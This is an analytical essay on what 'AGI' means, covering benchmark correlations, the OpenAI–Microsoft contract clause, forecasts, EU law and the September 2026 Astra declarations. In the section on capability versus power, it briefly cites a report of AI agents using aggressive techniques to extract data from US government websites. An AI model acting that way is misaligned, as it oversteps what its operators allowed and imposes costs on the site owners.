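Although AI abilities are uneven, models' scores on different tests are closely related. David Ilić (2023) applied factor analysis, the method psychologists use to calculate g, to the results of 1,232 language models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another. One factor accounted for about 85 per cent of the variance in their scores. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) analysed around a hundred models and found that the first principal component accounted for nearly 80 per cent. If ten tests were all equally correlated, each pair would have to correlate at about 0.78 for the first component to account for 80 per cent, far more than the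 0.3 in the earlier example of g.

Epoch AI uses the same pattern in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. The index can compare models that were not tested on all the same benchmarks, because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together.

These findings are compatible with a jagged profile, because they concern different comparisons. A common factor describes how models differ from one another, while jaggedness describes how a model's strengths differ from a person's. Here are some invented scores out of 100:

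| | Science examination | Remembering last week |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 2 |
| Model B | 50 | 5 |
| Model C | 80 | 8 |
| Typical adult | 40 | 95 |

Among the three models, the two abilities correlate perfectly, and one factor accounts for all of the variance. Yet even the best model's memory would be alarming in a person. Calculating a correlation removes the average score on each test, so the result does not show that all the models did badly on memory. If every model had scored zero, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did for storing memories, the test would drop out of the analysis because it would have no variance.

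OpenAI's table shows both patterns. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for which the company lists both scores, as one would expect if some general ability had improved. But the gains varied greatly. Astra scored 1.4 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 42 points higher on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of research tasks written by scientists. On a test of reading sheet music for string quartets, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1. OpenAI chose the tests, however, and a company has little reason to include one on which its new model did worse.

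The common factor is probably so large in part because the models in these studies differed greatly in size and age. Nearly all mental abilities would correlate strongly in a group of people aged three to thirty, since older children are better than toddlers at almost everything. Ruan and his co-authors found that, within a family of models, general capability rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used for training. Many leaderboard entries are also modified copies of the same few models, so 1,232 models provide much less evidence than 1,232 people would.

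The ranking of models varies more from test to test when they are of similar strength. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored higher than Claude Opus 5 on FrontierMath Tier 4 (87.8 per cent to 73.2) but lower on AutomationBench (17.4 to 26.9). An employer can reasonably expect a new model with the best overall score to be better than one from two years ago at most things, but she would have to try this year's leading models on her own work to choose between them.

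The common factor is evidence that developers are improving many abilities together, which did not happen with chess programs. It does not show that the models have the human kind of general ability, or whether they can do something that no model in the sample could do.

### Specialised systems

Narrow systems are still the best at some tasks. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. In a blind competition in 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements, which could take months or years for a single protein. The predictions were compared with experiments because no person can work out these shapes unaided with similar accuracy. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is, so biologists know where to be careful. But it can't hold a conversation about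 what the protein does or write a grant application.

Stockfish is a similar case. It examines millions of chess positions a second, using a scoring method that its developers have tuned for that one game. Chess suits this treatment because the rules never change, every game ends in a clear result, and developers can generate as many practice games as they like. Protein structures offered a comparable advantage, because biologists had already determined well over a hundred thousand of them by experiment. Few professions have a single goal that is so easy to score, which may be why no comparable system exists for social work.

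Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, think developers should build many more specialist systems. They argue that large general models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, which already have precise systems of concepts. For other fields, they propose writing down the important concepts and relations explicitly, then using these to train a small model. One of their examples of what such structure can do is AlphaGeometry, which combined a learned model with a program for logical deduction in geometry and solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

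Belova and colleagues make a strong case that specialist models cost less, because a small model uses much less energy per question. Their case that specialists perform better is less certain. General models have since reached gold-medal standard at academic olympiads and solved most of FrontierMath, so a specialist's lead may not last. Belova and colleagues also want a general model to receive each request, divide it up and send the parts to suitable specialists. Such a system could be very broad, as a hospital is broader than any of its doctors. But the general model would still need to understand the whole request well enough to divide it correctly, and the NeurIPS experiment suggests that this kind of judgement can be harder than the work itself.

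General models can also match a specialized system's performance by using that system as a tool. An agent with access to a computer can run Stockfish and play its moves, just as a biologist can use AlphaFold without being able to predict a protein's shape herself.

### Expert, general model and specialist

Learning on the job is the hardest difference to express as a score. Experts get better with each case, provided they get good feedback. A general model can pick up an unfamiliar game within a session, as Astra did in ARC-AGI-3, but the model itself normally stays the same until its developer retrains it. Huxiu points out that Astra invented a notation for those games and then discarded it instead of building on it in the next task.

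OpenAI has partly made up for this in its programming tool, Codex, where Astra can keep notes during a long project and search its earlier work. The notes may record why an earlier repair failed. They are more like a colleague's handover file than years of practice, because reading about a hundred patients does not give someone the judgement of the doctor who treated them. Very good notes might still be enough for many jobs, but no test described here has run long enough to show whether they are.

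| | Human expert | General model | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Similar to other educated adults, with expert skill in one or a few domains | Most academic subjects and many kinds of computer work; little evidence here on physical work | One task or a small family of tasks |
| Peak level | The best human work in the domain, including open-ended research | At or above specialists on many examination questions; mixed on professional work and research | Far above any person in cases such as chess and protein structure |
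| Reliability | Good on familiar tasks with regular patterns and clear feedback; poor without them | High on short questions; much lower on long tasks and hard for people to predict | High on the kind of problem it was built for; useless on most others |
| Learning on the job | Slow, but continues for years and builds lasting skill | Fast within a session; notes can carry facts forward, but lasting skill mostly needs retraining | Usually none until developers release a new version |

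## What the term AGI did in contracts, forecasts, laws and announcements

Researchers can compare AI systems with human experts without deciding whether to call any of the systems AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI needed a way to decide, because their agreement made valuable rights depend on whether a system counted as AGI. Forecasters also need a definition before anyone can check their predictions, and lawmakers need one before they can regulate general systems.

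### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause through the companies' public statements. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft would therefore have no commercial right to a system that counted as AGI. OpenAI's only published definition of AGI was in its charter and referred to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Willison points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition. The charter does not specify how much work counts as "most" or who should measure it, so two honest people could disagree about whether a system is AGI.

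The two companies also had opposite interests in whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide this, according to Fortune (2025), and that power may have given it leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

In December 2024 the news site The Information, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors, reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

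The profit threshold makes little sense as a definition of general intelligence. A narrow system that designed successful drugs might earn $100 billion, while a system as capable as any person might earn much less if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply. The threshold makes more sense as a commercial term, since Microsoft would keep its access until the technology could generate enough profit to pay the early investors everything they were owed. But accounts alone could not have shown whether the threshold had been met, because it reportedly concerned the ability to generate the profits, which someone would have had to judge before the money arrived.

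In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later OpenAI (2026) announced another set of terms. They compare as follows:

| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
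| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever progress OpenAI makes |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface | Until AGI | Ended; OpenAI may use any cloud provider |

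The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, but it is unclear what its members would have looked for. In a joint statement that Willison dates to 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contract's definition of AGI had not changed, but they did not say what it was. If it was still the profit threshold, the panel would have needed expertise in finance more than in AI. If it was closer to the charter's definition, the panel would have faced the usual disagreements about how broad and how capable a system must be and how to compare it with humans, and billions of dollars would have depended on the verdict.

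OpenAI's April announcement never mentions AGI, so the end of the clause was at first an inference. The announcement says only that the payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this that the clause was dead, "as far as I can tell". Field's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, in The Verge, reported that the companies had officially dropped it, but its argument relied on the same phrase. That phrase covers the payments but not Microsoft's rights to the research methods, which had also depended on AGI.

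Better evidence came on 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Asked at that day's press briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, its president, Greg Brockman, replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The contract is still unpublished, but Microsoft could easily have contradicted him if he was wrong.

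Microsoft and OpenAI had used "AGI" to set how long Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology and how long OpenAI would make payments under their partnership. For the payments, they later replaced the term with a date and a cap, which anyone with access to the accounts can check.

### Forecasts that depend on the definition

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had already been achieved. He was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, whose unusual test was whether AI could start a technology business and build it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). According to R&D World, Huang had in mind an agent that makes an app which is briefly worth that much and then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

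Huang's version of the test requires little breadth, and perhaps little skill. If 10,000 agents each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making such an app, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 per cent.

The forecasting site Metaculus asks about more specific achievements. On 26 July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028, and about 1,900 expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. To meet the first definition, a single system has to do four things:

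- hold a typed conversation well enough to pass for a person
- answer 90 per cent of a set of questions about what ambiguous pronouns refer to
- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play

The second definition has a longer and harder conversation test that includes images and sound. It also requires the system to score high on exam questions from many subjects and on programming problems, and to control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from the instructions.

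The two questions attract similar numbers of forecasters on the same site, so most of the four-year difference probably comes from the definitions. The model car requirement is the most likely reason for the later date, because language models already do well on examinations. Forecasters were still waiting for the weaker system in 2026, even though models had already reached gold-medal standard at mathematical olympiads. A system could be far better at mathematics than the question's author had in mind and still fail the SAT condition, which allows fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data. That rule is difficult to meet for a model trained on much of the internet.

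The Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). A system counts only if it is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median year was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The experts' median estimate was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would therefore give AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so saying that experts expect AGI in 2050 would overstate their confidence.

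| Source, 2026 | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, March | An AI makes a business worth $1 billion, even briefly | Already |
| Metaculus, July | One system passes four tests of conversation, language, mathematics and learning a game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | One system passes harder tests and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May | A system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

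The dates vary partly because the definitions differ and partly because the forecasters disagree about the speed of progress. The dates are useless for planning without the conditions attached to them. The last row matters most to a government that expects to retrain office workers, because a system could meet the conditions in any other row without being able to replace an accountant.

### "Significant generality" in European law

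The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models" rather than AGI by name. It defines them as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is mainly about breadth and does not require a model to match people, so a model can legally count as general-purpose and still be worse than an ordinary adult at most things.

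"Significant generality" is vague too, but the European Commission made it easier to apply in guidelines published in July 2025. As an indication, a model counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose the 10²³ figure as typical of a model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) trained on a large amount of data. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. By this estimate, a model with a billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

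The threshold alone does not decide whether a model counts. In one of the Commission's examples, a model that only transcribes speech does not count because its range of tasks is too narrow, even though its training used ten times the threshold amount of computation.

Under the Act, every developer of a general-purpose model has basic duties, such as documenting how it trained and tested the model. Developers of models with "high-impact capabilities" have further duties, including assessing and reducing serious risks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It thus treats breadth of capability separately from level of capability, which most definitions of AGI do not. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. If each did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the training would have passed the threshold in about 28 hours. OpenAI's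 duties under the Act do not depend on whether anyone calls Astra AGI.

Training computation is an imperfect measure of ability, because a developer with better methods could train an equally capable model below the threshold. But developers can estimate computation in advance, so they know which duties to expect. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that on 2 August the Commission also gained the power to evaluate models itself if their documentation is inadequate or its scientific panel issues a warning.

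### The declarations of September 2026

Brockman ended the briefing on Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports him saying that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but would leave users to decide whether Astra qualified. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Brockman had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor.

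Brockman had been more specific in the spring, when he told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there". R&D World quotes him as expecting that within a couple of years AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. That score is weak evidence that Astra can do what Brockman described, though it doesn't prove that Astra can't, because the test may be harder than ordinary office work.

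Readers who accepted his invitation to decide for themselves also had to choose a definition. Forlini wrote that OpenAI defines AGI as a system that does all economically valuable work at least as well as humans. OpenAI's charter says "most" instead of "all", but requires the system to outperform humans. The Next Web described OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, with no mention of work. A model could easily meet one of these definitions and fail another.

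Under the charter's definition, the most relevant evidence would be a test of paid work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* calls it odd that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of this kind. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked significantly lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a related test that Artificial Analysis runs independently. Ranking models doesn't show how any of them compares with human workers, but it would be surprising if the first AGI did worse than an older model on a test so close to OpenAI's definition.

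Huang went further than Brockman, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and congratulating OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*. TechSpot reports that on an earnings call that summer he had called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. It is hard to see how AGI "for certain tasks" differs from narrow AI. Nvidia made the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and Huang argued on the same call that the industry needed more of them. He is therefore not an independent judge, though that doesn't make his claim false.

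The AGI Society examined both men's statements and found that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. This seems right. Huang had accepted Fridman's test in March, but his September post did not refer to it. The society adds that no test is generally accepted. Gary Marcus answered Huang with a test that he and Miles Brundage had proposed, a list of ten very different tasks. They would regard success at eight or more as strong evidence that a system is general.

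The society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped formalise and check it. The two models' combined abilities do not show that Astra itself is general.

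Two early advocates of AGI were unimpressed for different reasons. Joscha Bach objected to how inefficiently systems learn and think. He thought that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet or use vast computing power for simple questions. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His objection is about the level of ability, and it is weaker than it sounds, because a system that could do everything one accomplished scientist can do would satisfy several definitions of AGI. However, he was presumably speaking only of the tasks he had given it.

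The declarations had few practical consequences. OpenAI restricted Astra because the model had reached the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Testers can check for this ability directly, and a system could have it without being general. The US government saw Astra before its release, but under an executive order from June such reviews are voluntary and cannot be used as a licence. Investors also seem to have reacted little, judging by the headline of *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), which includes a promise to explain why the market doesn't care. The word did bring publicity. Siegler concluded that "AGI" had become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one.

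### Executives who had distanced themselves from the term

Until September, AI executives had tended to avoid the term. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* collects examples. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term", and his company began to talk about building an AI that could do research on its own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had always disliked the term, and its president, Daniela Amodei, called it outdated. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce described AGI as marketing "hypnosis".

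Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that AGI as defined in his company's contract would not arrive any time soon, and that a company claiming to have reached AGI would just be "benchmark hacking". He may well have believed this, but he also had a financial reason to say it while the clause was in force.

Gizmodo suspects that the companies were backing away from a promise they couldn't keep, because language models will never reach AGI. That may be part of the explanation, but executives could also dislike the word because it is vague. Brockman found it vague even as he announced the AGI era. He returned to the word just over four months after the new Microsoft terms. OpenAI may have been waiting until the word had no legal consequences, or it may have used the word because it had a much stronger model to announce. The timing alone can't show which reason mattered.

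OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which it published after pausing some of its training in September, uses the term "superintelligence" and not "AGI". It proposes requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. To pass the first, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

OpenAI would set these thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive words before seeing each one. Its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, and OpenAI calls the measure its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

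Companies could compare perplexity without agreeing on what "general" means, but they would have to use the same text and adjust for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. Perplexity also misses much of what a model gains from later training or from its harness. OpenAI accepts that developers would also need other evaluations and some judgement. Regulators would still have to find out which abilities and dangers tend to appear at each level of perplexity.

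## Whether the term AGI clarifies or confuses

When Microsoft and OpenAI revised their payment terms, they replaced the term "AGI" with a date and a cap. Several researchers think other people should replace it too. Others think the term is still useful, or would be if people defined it better.

### A word that worked better from a distance

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks AGI was once a useful term. She describes it as a fuzzy cloud of related ideas with no single centre. In the early 2000s, when a typical AI program could only do one task, such as filtering spam or detecting card fraud, all of those ideas were far from being realised. Someone who mentioned AGI might have meant a machine that matched people or one that surpassed them, but listeners knew roughly what to imagine. If AI's abilities had then improved evenly, from the level of a schoolchild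 to that of a graduate, one system might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

AI abilities have improved unevenly, so the best systems now meet some definitions of AGI and miss others. Toner notes that serious people announced AGI's arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was at least a decade away. She imagines three people who think they are discussing the same thing. One means OpenAI's model o3 with tools, another means AI that could run a civilisation without people, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a human brain. They could agree on every fact about current systems and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

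Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used different definitions of AGI to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on performance but failed under those based on levels of capability, psychological tests or efficient learning. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and sceptics of the whole concept would refuse to judge it. Working alone, Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so individual verdicts may be wrong or out of date. The disagreement between the verdicts is harder to dismiss because they all concern the same claim.

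The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared the term "AGI" to "the Bay Area", the region around San Francisco, as a driving destination. A driver leaving Chicago only needs to know that the destination is the Bay Area. Near the end of the trip, the passengers have to choose between Oakland and San Jose, and they may argue, but the Bay Area still exists. Similarly, people argue about whether Astra is AGI but not about whether the chess engine Stockfish is, which suggests that the term has some meaning.

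This comparison explains the arguments, but it also supports Toner, since a driver near the end of the trip needs a more specific destination than "the Bay Area". It also assumes that the possible destinations are close together. Aguilera Briones cites a survey in which experts' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2116. Either the experts saw a difference that would take 69 years to bridge, or they were reacting to the wording. If it was the wording, people may not know what to imagine even when they are given a carefully phrased definition.

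A vague word can still be useful, as Toner accepts of "love" and "justice". "Tall" has no exact threshold, but "look for a tall man" is good advice unless everyone in the room is about the same height. With "AGI", it is also unclear what to measure. A speaker can make "tall" exact by giving a height in centimetres, but to make "AGI" exact they must first choose between breadth, level and adaptability, and two speakers can choose differently without noticing. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), much of the confusion about whether AGI is near comes from people using different definitions without saying so.

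### Whether anything happens at the threshold

In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that better definitions would not solve the problem, because no threshold has the consequences people expect of AGI. When the atomic bomb exploded, its makers knew they had succeeded, and it soon changed world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have neither such a clear moment of success nor such rapid effects. Even if a system met an agreed definition, companies would still have to build products around it, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments would have to change laws. Similar changes took decades with electricity and computers.

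Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 per cent a year. At 2 per cent a year, an economy doubles in 35 years and grows about sevenfold in a century, so it can change enormously without changing much in any one year. Sam Altman has also given up the idea that AGI will arrive at a single moment. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, he said in 2024 that people would probably not agree even on the year it arrived.

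Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI has so many definitions because people care about its effects but have to define it by properties of the system. A definition based on effects, such as outperforming people at most valuable work, depends partly on conditions outside the system. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. A definition based on a system's inner workings is hard to check. Test scores are easy to check, but developers can raise them without making a system more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could only tell in hindsight whether a system had been AGI.

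Little followed from the declarations of September 2026, which fits this argument. But this is weak evidence, because Astra meets only some of the less demanding definitions of AGI, and most people who expect an upheaval expect it from a more capable system.

Narayanan and Kapoor have themselves described such a system in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The article defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt and work together without supervision at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that if companies built and deployed this within a decade, "things would not be normal at all". Some level of ability would therefore have enormous consequences. Narayanan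 and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory could reach it without slow feedback from the real world, but this prediction about AI doesn't show that the term is flawed.

There is also reason to expect large effects near one threshold, the full automation of AI research. Suppose AI takes over half the work and does it instantly. People still need as long as before for the other half, so research can at most double in speed. If AI does 90 per cent, the limit is ten times the original speed, and at 99 per cent it is a hundred times. At 100 per cent, human working speed no longer sets a limit. Automating the last few tasks therefore raises the limit much more than automating the first few.

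Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that progress would run away, because computing power and the time it takes to collect data would still limit it. They admit they could be wrong and want early warning systems for runaway progress. But they point out that definitions of AGI do not measure whether a system can automate AI research. A system could count as AGI without this ability, or have it without counting as AGI. People worried about runaway progress would do better to name the ability that worries them.

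Narayanan and Kapoor also say that discussions of AGI's dangers confuse capability with power. A system's power depends on what people allow it to do, and they can choose to keep even a capable system under supervision. The distinction is useful, but a more capable system may be better at doing things nobody meant to allow. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* mentions a report by the research group Transluce on AI agents that used aggressive techniques to get public data from US government websites. "AGI" is a poor name for this danger too, since an agent could use such techniques without being able to do most human work.

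### A table in which every definition fails

Goldfeder and colleagues, who deny that people are general, apply three tests to definitions of AGI. A definition must be feasible, so that a machine could in theory meet it. It must be consistent, so that anything it calls general really is general. It must also be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They reject every definition in their table:

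| Definition, in brief | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult | Not consistent | Human thinking is not general |
| "Morris and colleagues": outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not consistent | Covers only valuable work |
| Hassabis: does nearly any cognitive task people can | Not consistent | Covers only human tasks, and only cognitive ones |
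| Chollet: acquires skills efficiently | Not consistent | Chollet admits that people are general only in a limited sense |
| Morris and colleagues: does a wide range of tasks at or above human level | Not feasible | Would need unlimited resources |
| Legg and Hutter: achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | Would need unlimited resources |
| OpenAI: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not assessable | The list of tasks to test keeps growing |

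Goldfeder and colleagues count the sentence from OpenAI's charter as two definitions. They credit the first to Morris and colleagues, who had only quoted it. Their two verdicts do not contradict each other, because they note that some definitions fail for several reasons and that they give only one reason for each.

A more serious problem is that no definition of AGI could pass both of the first two tests. Goldfeder and colleagues call a definition inconsistent if it covers only some tasks and infeasible if it covers all tasks. Most of the table therefore repeats one objection, which assumes that "general" means "covering everything". Two of the verdicts are doubtful even on that reading. Morris and colleagues ask for a wide range of tasks, which need not be unlimited. Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score, so it doesn't require anyone to build the highest-scoring agent.

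Goldfeder and colleagues expect readers to object that this is only semantics. They answer that words matter when a field is choosing its goal, because researchers who think people are general may aim only to imitate people. That could happen, but the word "general" did not stop Morris and her co-authors from including a level above all humans in their grid.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to tasks humans cannot do but that "have utility". They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. SAI passes their consistency test because its name does not include the word "general". Otherwise it is much like AGI, since a system that could learn every human job better than any human would be broader than most definitions of AGI require.

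SAI is also more feasible than a system that can already do everything, because it only has to learn each task when needed. Taken literally, SAI's definition fails for tasks that people already do perfectly. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so no machine can play it better. Changing "exceed" to "match or exceed" in the definition would fix this.

The third test is harder for SAI to pass. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined and say that the choice of definition hardly affects their argument. But measuring how fast a system learns requires deciding which tasks to count and how heavily. Suppose system A learns bookkeeping in 2 hours and protein analysis in 30, while system B needs 10 hours for each. If the tasks count equally, B is faster, with an average of 10 hours against 16. If bookkeeping gets 90 per cent of the weight, A is faster, with a weighted average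 of 4.8 hours against 10.

One candidate they mention for "utility" is economic value, but using it would mean assessing a growing list of valuable work, which they considered impossible when they criticized OpenAI's definition. They also set no time limit, so a system would qualify however long it took to learn a task such as plumbing. They could solve both problems by choosing a set of tasks and a deadline, as ARC Prize chose a set of games, but OpenAI could fix its definition in the same way by choosing a list of jobs.

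### AGI as a goal for research

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object more to AGI's place in the field than to any one definition of it. They describe six traps. Researchers who share the word may wrongly assume that they share a goal. Vague goals lead to claims that nobody can refute, such as the claim that a model has "imagination", made without checking whether it has anything like the human ability. Choices about which abilities matter can look purely technical. Money or luck may decide what researchers pursue. The promise of a general tool lets researchers put off deciding what the tool is for. Most communities and disciplines have little say in these decisions.

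They also list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning. These include doing many tasks, handling data unlike the training data, taking several kinds of input, and accepting any problem stated in a general language. Making a model more general in one of these ways may not make it more general in the others.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field pursue many specific goals and let more people help choose them. They admit that a better definition of AGI might be enough, but they think the word's cultural associations would encourage hype however carefully researchers defined it. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, goes further and calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who played down AI's harm to the climate by saying that people were not organised to solve climate change anyway. The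 institute takes his reasoning to be that AGI has the best chance of solving it, so the data centres are worth building.

The institute's own history suggests that dropping the term "AGI" would not end the hype. In the 1980s, before the term existed, the US government spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised general advances in AI and failed by its own standards. Companies that want investment could make the same promises about "superintelligence" or just "AI".

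Specific goals can also be the wrong ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the industry committed to expert systems and neglected deep learning, the method behind today's language models. But expert systems had very specific goals, such as diagnosing lung disease, so the example supports trying many approaches more than it supports being specific. If the field wants one shared goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is at least as hard to define as AGI. They reply that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs. Those checks work for a hearing aid, but they are harder to apply to basic research that may find a use in twenty years.

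They accept that disputed words such as "privacy" and "fairness" can be useful. Engineers do not have to give up on fairness because they disagree about what it means. The warning about a false sense of agreement is still sound, because people who read a claim about AGI often do not know that the term has several definitions. Even if AGI is a bad target for a whole field, the term could be useful for describing a system.

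### What would be lost without the word

The term "AI" covers both spam filters and the most capable language models. Someone told that "AI" rejected her loan application can't tell whether a simple scoring program or a language model did it. The early advocates of AGI wanted a word for this kind of difference. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* quotes Goertzel's description of systems that have some self-understanding and self-control, solve varied problems, and learn to solve problems they did not know about when created.

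People can now describe that contrast in other ways. Toner thinks "AGI" stopped being useful as early as 2022, because ChatGPT was already general in a meaningful way that earlier systems weren't. Instead of dropping the term, people started to talk about "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which she implies means much the same thing. "General-purpose AI" distinguishes ChatGPT from a spam filter, but it doesn't distinguish today's systems from far more capable ones that might come later, so people would still need a word for those.

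Toner suggests "superintelligence", which she thinks is still far enough away to be a useful direction to point in. The term may not stay useful for long. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk then used the new term on earnings calls, although the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI". If officials use "super intelligence" for all AI, it will include existing systems as simple as spam filters. People will be tempted to apply any word for impressive future machines to present ones, so a replacement for "AGI" may have the same problem.

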